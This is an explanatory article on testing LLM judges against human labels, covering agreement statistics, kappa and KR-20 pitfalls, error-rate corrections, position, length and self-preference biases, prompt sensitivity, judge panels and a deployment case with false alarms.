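Testing a judge against human labels brings back some of the cost that developers adopted LLM judges to avoid, but they need labels only for a sample, perhaps a few hundred outputs, before the judge grades the rest. Some developers try to avoid even this by relying on other evidence, such as a judge's agreement with other judges or with itself, but a judge can do well on both measures and still be wrong.

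### Similar on one task, far apart on another

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges from nine companies, using about 541,000 judgements on three collections of answer pairs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which human experts said which answer they preferred. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows how often four of the judges matched the labels, excluding MT-Bench pairs that people called a tie.

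| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B look interchangeable on MT-Bench, but they are 29 points apart on JudgeBench, where Llama's score is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to Opus's score. The two benchmarks test different abilities. MT-Bench measures how well a judge predicts which answer people prefer, and people's own disagreements limit how well any judge can do. On JudgeBench, the judge has to find the mistake to pick the correct answer.

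Norman and colleagues emphasise changes in rank, such as Llama's fall from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Rank changes exaggerate the instability because all 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference there can move a judge several places. The 29-point gap doesn't have this problem. The study also switched off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before they answer, so some of these judges may do better in ordinary use.

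They recommend testing a judge on at least two public collections, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This would have exposed Llama's weakness, but it falls short of what Bavaresco and colleagues ask for. A company that wants to grade replies to insurance claims would still not know how well the judge grades them.

### What agreement among judges proves

If two judges give different answers to a yes/no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. Two judges that disagree on 20% of questions therefore can't have an average accuracy above 90%. Low agreement is a useful warning, and measuring it requires no human labels.

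High agreement proves much less. If two judges agree on 90% of questions, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because they could be right together or wrong together. Narrowing that range takes an assumption about their errors. Suppose both judges have the same accuracy a, above 50%, and make their errors independently. Then

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²,

and 90% agreement implies an accuracy of about 94.7%. But judges often share errors, because they have learned from similar text and are following the same instructions. The three judges that counted reports of a teammate's mistake as falsehoods all got the same badly worded question. A checklist can have the same effect. If one of its questions rewards the wrong thing, every judge that answers it carefully will make the same error.

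The CheckEval results for relevance show how widely agreement and accuracy can diverge. The table averages results across the three large open models that Lee and colleagues tested on SummEval.

| Quality | Agreement (κ), ratings | Agreement (κ), checklist | Correlation with people (ρ), ratings | Correlation with people (ρ), checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
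| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Fluency | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Agreement rose most on relevance, the only quality on which correlation with human labels did not improve. If a study had reported only agreement, relevance would have appeared to be where the checklist helped most.

The way Lee and colleagues calculated kappa may explain part of this. Their alpha and kappa values are almost identical, which suggests that they used the separate yes/no answers and not the final scores. But they do not say whether they pooled the answers to all 26 relevance questions or calculated kappa for each question and averaged the results, and either method would produce that match.

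Pooling can make agreement look much better than it is, even when the judges' answers vary from text to text. Suppose two judges answer four questions about each text. On the two easy questions, each judge says yes 95% of the time, and on the two hard ones 5% of the time, choosing the texts at random. On any one question, they agree

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the time, which is exactly what chance predicts, so kappa is 0. If a researcher pools all four questions, half of the answers are yes and chance agreement is only 50%:

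κ = (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81.

These judges agree only about which questions are hard, yet their kappa is close to the 0.88 for relevance.

The three people who answered the relevance questions reached a kappa of only 0.53, while every group of models in the study reached at least 0.67 on the same questions. This doesn't show that the models are more reliable than people, because the people answered for 100 summaries and the models for all 1,600, and kappa depends on the mix of summaries. When Lee and colleagues combined the models' answers with the people's, kappa fell to 0.49. Kappa for a group is roughly an average over its pairs, so if the models agreed about as well on these 100 summaries as on the full set, a typical person and a typical model must have agreed at less than 0.49. The models seem to have a common interpretation of the questions that people don't share.

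### Repeating the same bias

A developer can also run one judge several times and check whether it gives the same verdicts. Norman and colleagues ran each judge three to five times on each pair of answers, with the models' randomness set to its minimum, and showed the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an alpha of 0.992 between its own runs. But it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time. Each answer appeared once in each position, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the order changed.

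Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability with position bias, but in a milder form. Its repeatability was 0.988, and the answer in its favoured position won 62.5% of the time. That win rate was 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, so a developer can't assume that related models share a bias.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still favour one position, which Norman and colleagues call the "consistency–bias paradox". For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Only two judges combined a repeatability above 0.95 with a shift of more than 10 points towards one position. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable as those two and had much less position bias, so high repeatability isn't a sign of bias either, and developers have to measure the two separately.

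The study also found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. This is weaker evidence against a length bias than it seems. Better answers are often longer, so a judge that recognises quality should favour longer answers to some extent. To test whether a judge rewards padding, a researcher would have to vary an answer's length without changing its quality.

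### How ties widened the gap

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench overstates the judges' ability by 34 to 41 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% but kappa was 0.51. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance explains less than half of it.

They calculated raw agreement only on pairs for which people had named a winner. With two possible answers and chance at about 50%, kappa should be

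(0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

The paper's explanation is that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), so chance agreement is about a third. That would make kappa 0.77, even further from 0.51.

A likely reason is that the kappa calculation included the ties, though the paper doesn't say so. Suppose people called 15% of the pairs a tie, and the judge always named a winner. The judge would match people on 0.849 × 0.85 = 72% of all pairs, chance agreement would be 42.5%, and kappa would be 0.52. The 15% is invented, but the example shows that a modest share of ties could produce the reported figure.

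The other two collections support this explanation, because their labels have no ties. If p is the raw agreement and chance is 50%, kappa is 2p − 1, so the expected gap is p − (2p − 1) = 1 − p. The table gives averages over all 21 judges.

| Collection | Labels include ties | Raw agreement | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Yes | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | No | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
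| RewardBench | No | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The expected gap is about right when there are no ties, but far too small when there are some. It still makes sense to report kappa next to raw agreement, as long as both are calculated on the same pairs. Whether to count ties depends on what the judge is for. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better needs a judge that can recognise when two answers are equally good.

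### A statistic that a perfect judge can't improve

Exam boards have long estimated the reliability of a test from a single sitting. The usual coefficient for right/wrong questions, KR-20, is high when students who get one question right also tend to get the others right. Some researchers have started to apply such coefficients to LLM judges, treating outputs as students and checklist lines as exam questions. These coefficients can be computed from the judge's existing verdicts, without human labels.

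*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested this idea on answers whose correct verdicts were known. Zhu wrote ten claims for each of 15 science questions and built 210 short answers, each containing a random selection of the claims. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a similar sentence that had different content, so a judge couldn't just check whether the answer mentioned the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which claims each answer contained. It decided that one answer about refrigerators contained the claim that the liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

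For K checklist lines, where pⱼ is the share of outputs that meet line j and s² is the variance of the outputs' total scores,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²).

Zhu could score 180 of the answers. According to the correct labels, they contained 5.51 of the ten claims on average, with a standard deviation of 2.16. Each line was met about 55% of the time, so the sum is about 10 × 0.551 × 0.449 = 2.47, and

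KR-20 ≈ 10/9 × (1 − 2.47 / 2.16²) = 0.52.

The judge's verdicts gave a score of 0.5223, and the correct labels gave 0.5231. A developer who mistook 0.52 for the judge's reliability might replace the judge with a better one, but even a perfect judge would have produced a score of 0.52 on these answers.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that got 4.7% of verdicts wrong had a KR-20 of about 0.01 when all the answers were of similar quality and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. Haiku's KR-20 nearly matched that of the correct labels partly by luck. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which raised it again.

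Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that resemble pass/fail accuracy. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Both statistics are higher for the real judge than for a perfect judge. They were designed to measure other things. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, for example, treats the ten checklist lines as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often an answer's result matches the result it would deserve on the whole set. The estimate is useful for choosing checklist lines, but it doesn't measure whether the judge applied them correctly.

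### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

With correct labels, Zhu could directly measure the errors of the judge, Haiku. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so a developer could improve the judge considerably by rewriting a few lines.

The two error rates also make it possible to correct a score. Let p be the true share of lines that the outputs meet, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. The share q that the judge reports is

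q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a,

which gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a).

Researchers in medicine use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Across all 210 of Zhu's answers, the true share of claims present was 54.5%. At the measured error rates, a judge would report 0.545 × 0.999 + 0.455 × 0.104 = 59.2%. The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.592 − 0.104) / (0.999 − 0.104) = 0.545.

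A developer would measure the error rates on a labelled sample and apply the correction to a much larger set without labels. The result is only as precise as those error rates. The 95% interval for Haiku's false-accept rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, which puts the corrected share between 52% and 57%. A poor judge also makes the correction unstable. If the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the bad cases and wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones, the denominator is 0.3, so the correction more than triples any error in q.

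A developer who only wants to rank two chatbots may not need the correction. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the measured difference between them shrinks but their order stays the same. With Haiku's rates, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 17.9.

A judge can rank two chatbots in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose chatbot A truly meets 60% of the checklist lines and chatbot B meets 62%. The judge never rejects a point that is there, but it accepts 15% of A's missing points, because A writes so smoothly, and 5% of B's. A then scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 66%, and B scores 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.05 = 64%. Correcting both scores with one average error rate would leave them in the wrong order, so the developer needs separate human labels for each chatbot.

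The choice of outputs to label also matters. If 90% of outputs are good, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten bad ones. Even if the judge catches all ten, its true false-accept rate could be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). *LLJ Cards* recommends labelling hard cases as well as a random sample. The hard cases help measure the error rates, as long as the developer doesn't choose them based on the judge's mistakes. The random sample is still needed to estimate how common failures are.

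### When people disagree about the correct label

Zhu knew the correct labels because the answers were created to fit them. Most developers have to rely on people, who often disagree, as SummEval's experts did before they reconsidered their scores. Defenders of LLM judges can reasonably ask why a model should have to match labels that people can't reproduce.

Mistakes in the labels can make a good judge look bad, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the human labeller gets 5% of both the good and the bad ones wrong. The labeller marks 95 of the bad outputs and 45 of the good ones as bad, 140 in total. A perfect judge would accept those 45 good outputs, so its measured false-accept rate would be 45/140, or 32%. To correct for this, the developer can ask a second person to check the cases where the judge and the label differ, only 50 outputs in this example,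 without telling them which verdict is the judge's. This doesn't find cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake, so the second person should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

Human labellers sometimes disagree because their backgrounds differ, not because one of them made a mistake. *LLJ Cards* cites research in which people who were familiar with gang-related activity labelled posts about it very differently from people who weren't. More labels from the second group would have made the average more stable but not more correct. Before collecting any labels, a developer in that position has to decide whose judgement should count.

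One person may consider several labels acceptable for the same item. For example, a person asked whether a sarcastic reply is rude might find both yes and no defensible. If the form allows only one answer, people may tend to choose no and the model yes, even though they understand the reply the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) proposes letting people mark every label they consider reasonable. In its experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight models, judges selected using the usual single-choice labels sometimes performed about 30% worse than those selected using the fuller labels.

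These are reasons to collect human labels more carefully, but they don't support replacing the labels with agreement among models. Models may agree on an ambiguous question only because they interpret it the same way.

### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree, a developer can ask whether the judge does as well as one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It works as follows:

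1. At least three people and the judge label the same outputs.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each output, the researcher calculates what share of the other people chose the judge's label, and what share chose the label of the person set aside.
3. The judge earns a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both earn a point.
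4. A significance test checks whether the judge's average is higher than the person's average minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The paper suggests 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

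Suppose three people label an output pass, fail and pass, and the judge says pass. If we set aside the second person's label, the other two are both pass. The judge matches them and the second person doesn't, so only the judge earns a point. If we instead set aside the first person's label, the other two are fail and pass. The judge and the first person each match one of them, so both earn a point.

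Suppose that over 100 outputs, the judge does strictly better than one person on 8, strictly worse on 12, and equally well on 80. The judge earns 88 points and the person 92, so the judge's average is 0.04 lower, with a standard error of about 0.045. The judge succeeds against this person with an allowance of 0.15 (p ≈ 0.01) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09). The developer sets the allowance according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up for a cheaper judge.

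Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections of labels. Some of the models could replace people on some of the tasks, which agrees with Bavaresco and colleagues' findings.

In its basic form, the test is easy to pass when one label is rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 outputs, passing 90 and failing 10. A judge that passes every output scores 0.90, and each expert scores 1.00. The difference of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03, is far enough below the test's 0.2 allowance for experts that the judge succeeds against all three. Developers can prevent this by giving the rare label more weight or by also requiring a low false-accept rate. The test is also easy to pass if the human labelers are careless, since the judge only has to do about as well as they did.

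### What to report about a judge

Zhu recommends choosing each statistic according to the question it can answer. The table combines that advice with the checks that Norman and colleagues propose.

| Question | What to report | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge wrong, and in which direction? | False-accept and false-reject rates, overall and for each checklist line | Correct labels |
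| Does the order of two answers affect the verdict? | How often each position wins when every pair appears in both orders | Twice as many judgements |
| Does the judge repeat its verdicts? | Agreement over at least three runs | Repeated runs |
| Does the wording of the prompt affect the verdict? | How much verdicts vary across several wordings | Several versions of the prompt |
| Do the checklist lines tend to rank outputs in the same order? | KR-20, with the spread of the outputs' scores | Only the judge's verdicts |

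Only the check in the first row shows whether the judge is right. The checks in the second, third and fourth rows can expose a faulty judge without labels, so it makes sense to run them first.

A report should also count the outputs the judge failed to grade. In Zhu's study, 30 of the judge's 210 responses did not contain ten readable verdicts. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge was right about 92.8% of the answers it graded, but only 79.5% of all answers if each failure counts as an error.

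*LLJ Cards* covers the rest of the process with 45 questions on five cards. Developers fill in the first two before choosing a model, stating who will use the results, what the judge should measure, and what the criteria leave out. The other three cover the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Developers record the exact model version and the date of use, the full prompt, how the system computes the score, and what harm a wrong result could do. The cards set no minimum accuracy, because an error rate acceptable for sorting book reviews could be dangerous for summaries of medical records. A team could answer all 45 questions honestly about a judge that performs badly, so it still needs to measure the judge's error rates.

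*LLJ Cards* asks developers to report every version they tried during the trial phase and why they stopped. This is especially important because developers usually try several models and prompts and keep the one that agrees best with their labels. Its score on those labels will be too high, since some of its lead over the alternatives is luck. Developers should also set some labelled outputs aside and use them only once, to test the final version.

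Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so even a careful test may go out of date. Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. A developer who keeps the labelled outputs can rerun the judge on them every month and look for changes, without paying for new labels.

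## Which errors a checklist removes and which remain

A judge with a checklist usually sees one output instead of two and answers narrow questions instead of a broad one. Showing a single output removes position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Narrow questions reduce some other errors but don't remove them, because part of each comes from the judge model or from the way the questions are written.

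### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping the order of two answers can change a judge's verdict. Wang and colleagues described the same problem that year in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small judge, and 11.7–14.7% for four MiniMax models. Some of the 2026 judges that Norman and colleagues tested also clearly favoured one position.

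An answer's position matters most when the two answers are about equally good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and let the judges call a tie. Llama 3.1 8B picked the same position in both orders for 58 of the pairs, Qwen2.5 14B for 32 and Qwen2.5 32B for 5. When the two texts were identical, all three judges called a tie every time.

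Larger tests with identical texts gave similar results. Two newer set-ups, each with a neutral and a strict prompt, never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 trials per prompt, which puts the true rate below about 3%. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one twice in 102 trials. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 trials where both answers were blank, but declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text. Pooling these trials would give a false preference rate of 67% and hide the fact that every false preference came from blank input.

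A judge that applies a checklist to one output at a time can't favour an output because of its position, since it sees only one. A developer can still compare two chatbots by scoring their answers separately, but this gives up the direct comparison that worked better for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The order of the checklist questions and answer options can still matter. Wei and colleagues found that a judge's earlier answers influenced its later ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the answer options in case the judge prefers a particular position.

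Grading a blank reply is a useful test of checklists too. A blank reply fails "Does the reply list three side effects?" but passes "Is the reply free of repetition?", so a checklist with many questions like the second gives it points.

### Length, layout and missing content

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) describes how judges can mistake length for quality. In the study of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

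*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures across the full set, so the differences appear mainly on 245 hard pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. On those pairs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better answer both before and after a formal rewrite in 73.9% of cases. When the flawed answer was instead padded to twice its length, the figure was only 32.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both tests.

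Padding a reply shouldn't change the answer to a specific checklist question, such as whether the reply lists three side effects. But a checklist that mostly lists things to include rewards length even if the judge has no preference for it, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their trained models.

Checklists can help more with missing content. Li and colleagues' test set had 30 pairs in which the flawed answer left out a qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall on that set, picked the complete answer in only 36.7% of those pairs. Guessing would give 50%, which falls just inside the 95% interval because the sample is so small. A checklist item about the qualification can direct the judge to it, but only if the checklist's writer thought to include it.

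The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source tool that tests judges on single outputs, which is closer to how checklists work. Developers supply their own judge, instructions and data. A language model then rewrites each output, sometimes changing only its layout, wording or length, and sometimes changing it so that the correct verdict is reversed. People can review the rewrites before the judge grades them.

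Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges gave yes/no verdicts on two collections about harmful content, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and scores from 1 to 6 on student essays from PERSUADE. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| What the judge received | FORTRESS (yes/no) | HarmBench (yes/no) | PERSUADE (1 to 6) |
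|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, repeated | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Changed spacing or indentation | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
| A paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| A longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| A shorter version | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| A version with the opposite correct verdict | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more robust when they give yes/no verdicts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing gets half of yes/no verdicts right but only a sixth of scores from 1 to 6, and the tasks also differ. The other rows also need to be compared with the top row. On HarmBench, judges did better on longer versions than on unchanged text, so there is no sign that length made them worse, but on FORTRESS they did 18 points worse on the longer versions. Most tests used only 10 to 16 texts, too few to support firm conclusions from such gaps.

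The last row is the most worrying for checklists. When the correct verdict had flipped, the judges gave the new verdict only 50% of the time on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. Some of the rewrites may have been faulty, but a yes/no format doesn't help a judge that fails to detect the change.

### The judge's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes judges' bias toward their own outputs. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may actually be better. The test has to account for quality, for example by having people label the outputs and then comparing how often the judge accepts equally bad answers from its own model and from others.

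Recent evidence on how much judges favor their own writing is thin. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the planted errors and checked whether it did unusually well as a judge. It ranked sixth of seven. But GPT-4o had also written the correct answers in those pairs, so any bias toward its own style would have cancelled out.

A checklist probably helps when a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a reply gives a date, because the judge has little room for taste. A question like "Does the reply sound natural?" leaves as much room for taste as a rating does. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious form of bias, where a judge favors its own company's models. But a developer comparing several companies' models can't avoid all of those companies, and needs separate human labels for each company's models.

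### Harsh and lenient judges

LLM judges differ greatly in how generously they score. Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that LLMs graded essays lower than people did, but *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked exam papers for Poland's National Board of Appeal more generously than the human committee did. The model gave the best paper 90 points and a much worse one 85.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the largest recent measurement, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most generous judges were 219 points apart on average. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so reporting only correlation would have made them look nearly interchangeable. Repeating the scoring made each judge's average steadier, but not as accurate as a second trained human's score.

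A yes/no question replaces the scale with a single threshold, but judges can still set it in different places. One may accept a passing mention of a side effect, while another requires an explanation. Asgari and colleagues' six handwritten checks brought three Claude models to nearly the same pass rate, which suggests that precise questions remove most of this difference. Even then, a judge can be lenient on every item. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims.

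Human scores are the more dependable remedy. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error in a judge's level. In the worst case, this cut the false-fail share at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. Judges still disagreed about particular essays.

### The wording of the prompt

Small changes to the instructions can change a judge's scores, one of the problems covered in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The graded texts take the place of students, and four versions of a prompt take the place of questions: the original, one with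 typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

The model gives each text a hidden quality θ, which is the same under every version. The probability that version p gives the text a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θ − βₚₖ))),

where αₚ is how sharply the version separates good texts from bad, and βₚₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not. Take a text with θ = 1 and a prompt with α = 2. If the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of at least a 4. If a typing error moves the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

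Choi and colleagues then calculate two figures. Prompt consistency, C_V, compares how much quality varies among texts with the same score across the four versions, and lower is better. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty. They accept a C_V of up to 0.10 and a reliability of at least 0.70.

On SummEval, only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality met both standards. For fluency, GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 and GPT-4o mini had 0.60. On Topical-Chat, more detailed instructions usually made judges more consistent. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but it made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five qualities.

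If a new wording made the judge take one point off every score, C_V would hardly change, because the same texts would still be grouped together. A developer who uses a pass mark would notice the drop immediately, so it is worth checking the average score under each wording too.

Choi and colleagues used a single yes/no question for each of two Topical-Chat qualities, though they did not test checklists. Reliability was only 0.34–0.53 for whether a reply was understandable and about 0.7 for whether it made proper use of its fact. For naturalness, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability to 0.91–0.95. One yes/no answer carries little information about a broad quality, which is why methods such as CheckEval ask dozens of questions and average the answers, but each of those questions has to be worded well.

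Wording can also change how much evidence the judge requires. Usami and colleagues' strict prompt told judges to be more cautious about naming a winner. With Qwen2.5 32B, it reduced wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204, but increased ties from 1 to 67, although every pair had a labelled winner. The share of correct choices fell from 82% to 59%. A checklist that tells the judge to answer no whenever it is unsure similarly reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

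### One impression across many lines

Teachers who like an essay's style may also mark its argument generously, which educational researchers call the halo effect. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu et al., 2024) raises a related question about language models. A checklist is open to this error when the judge answers all the lines in one call, because a good impression from one line can carry over to the next.

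Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains among a judge's sub-scores after accounting for how good each essay is and how harsh the judge is. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this correlation. Trained human raters also show halo, and a comparison on the same essays gave no credible evidence that the LLM judges showed more.

Separate calls reduce halo, but they don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human labels, which cover student answers, essays, chatbot replies and dialogue. The judges gave 5,003 verdicts one line at a time, then read each output's whole list in a single call. Of the 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set:

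- 16 showed accuracy within five percentage points either way.
- 7 were inconclusive.
- 2 favoured judging the lines together, by about 6 points each, both on essays by learners of English.
- 2 favoured judging them separately, by 4.5 and 5.3 points.

On the two sets containing only yes/no lines, all six comparisons fell in the first group, so the choice seems to make little difference to accuracy for ordinary checklists. The study didn't measure halo, and two methods can be equally accurate while making different errors. If a developer wants to know which of several qualities a reply lacks, separate calls are still safer.

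Judging checklist lines separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations, which the judge has to write for every line either way. Providers also charge less for instructions that repeat from one request to the next.

### Replacing the judge

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human labels. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a clear gain, and only on two of the sets. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognize misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Between successive MiniMax releases, accuracy on the pairwise tests changed by no more than 2.2 points.

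Average scores can change while accuracy stays the same. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two terms could have mistaken such a shift for a decline in its students' writing. Rescoring the same 20 essays under both versions would have caught four of the five shifts.

Some judges are also easier to mislead than others. In Li and colleagues' stress test, text written to influence the verdict lowered the scores of seven judges by between 11 and 47 points on average.

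### Why panels help less than expected

Using several judges might cancel out one judge's bias. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes the best-known version of this idea, which Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses a panel of smaller models from different families and combines their verdicts with a voting rule.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

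0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

The panel is right nearly 90% of the time. But if all three always make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time, like any one of them. Between these extremes, the gain depends on the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard model of correlated votes, which the Qwen3 and MiniMax study uses, gives these results for three judges:

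| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

The measured correlations between errors fall near the bottom of the table. In panels made by running one model several times on LLMBar, they were 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions on LLMBar were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 points when they allowed for correlation. The second fit was likely to be close because the correlations came from the same votes, but the assumption of independence clearly failed. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independent errors would predict.

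Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. They expected the different designs to produce different errors, but on Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. On Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

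Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items labelled by several people, 62 were on items those people disagreed about. The result for the developer is the same either way. Using a decision model first and passing its uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. Panels did no better, and in Dev and colleagues' small test on records of agents' actions, the best panel of three also only matched the best single judge, at 90.6%.

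A panel of judge models is most useful when its members make errors for different reasons. If three models make errors because the same checklist line is ambiguous, rewriting the line takes less work than adding a fourth model.

### Twenty-one evaluators at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers and students, uses 21 LLM evaluators to check replies for particular faults, such as mishandling a student in crisis, flattery or a false claim. The evaluators run after a reply has been sent, and staff review the replies they flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed this system. A second judge did not confirm 94% of 140,000 flags, and an upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

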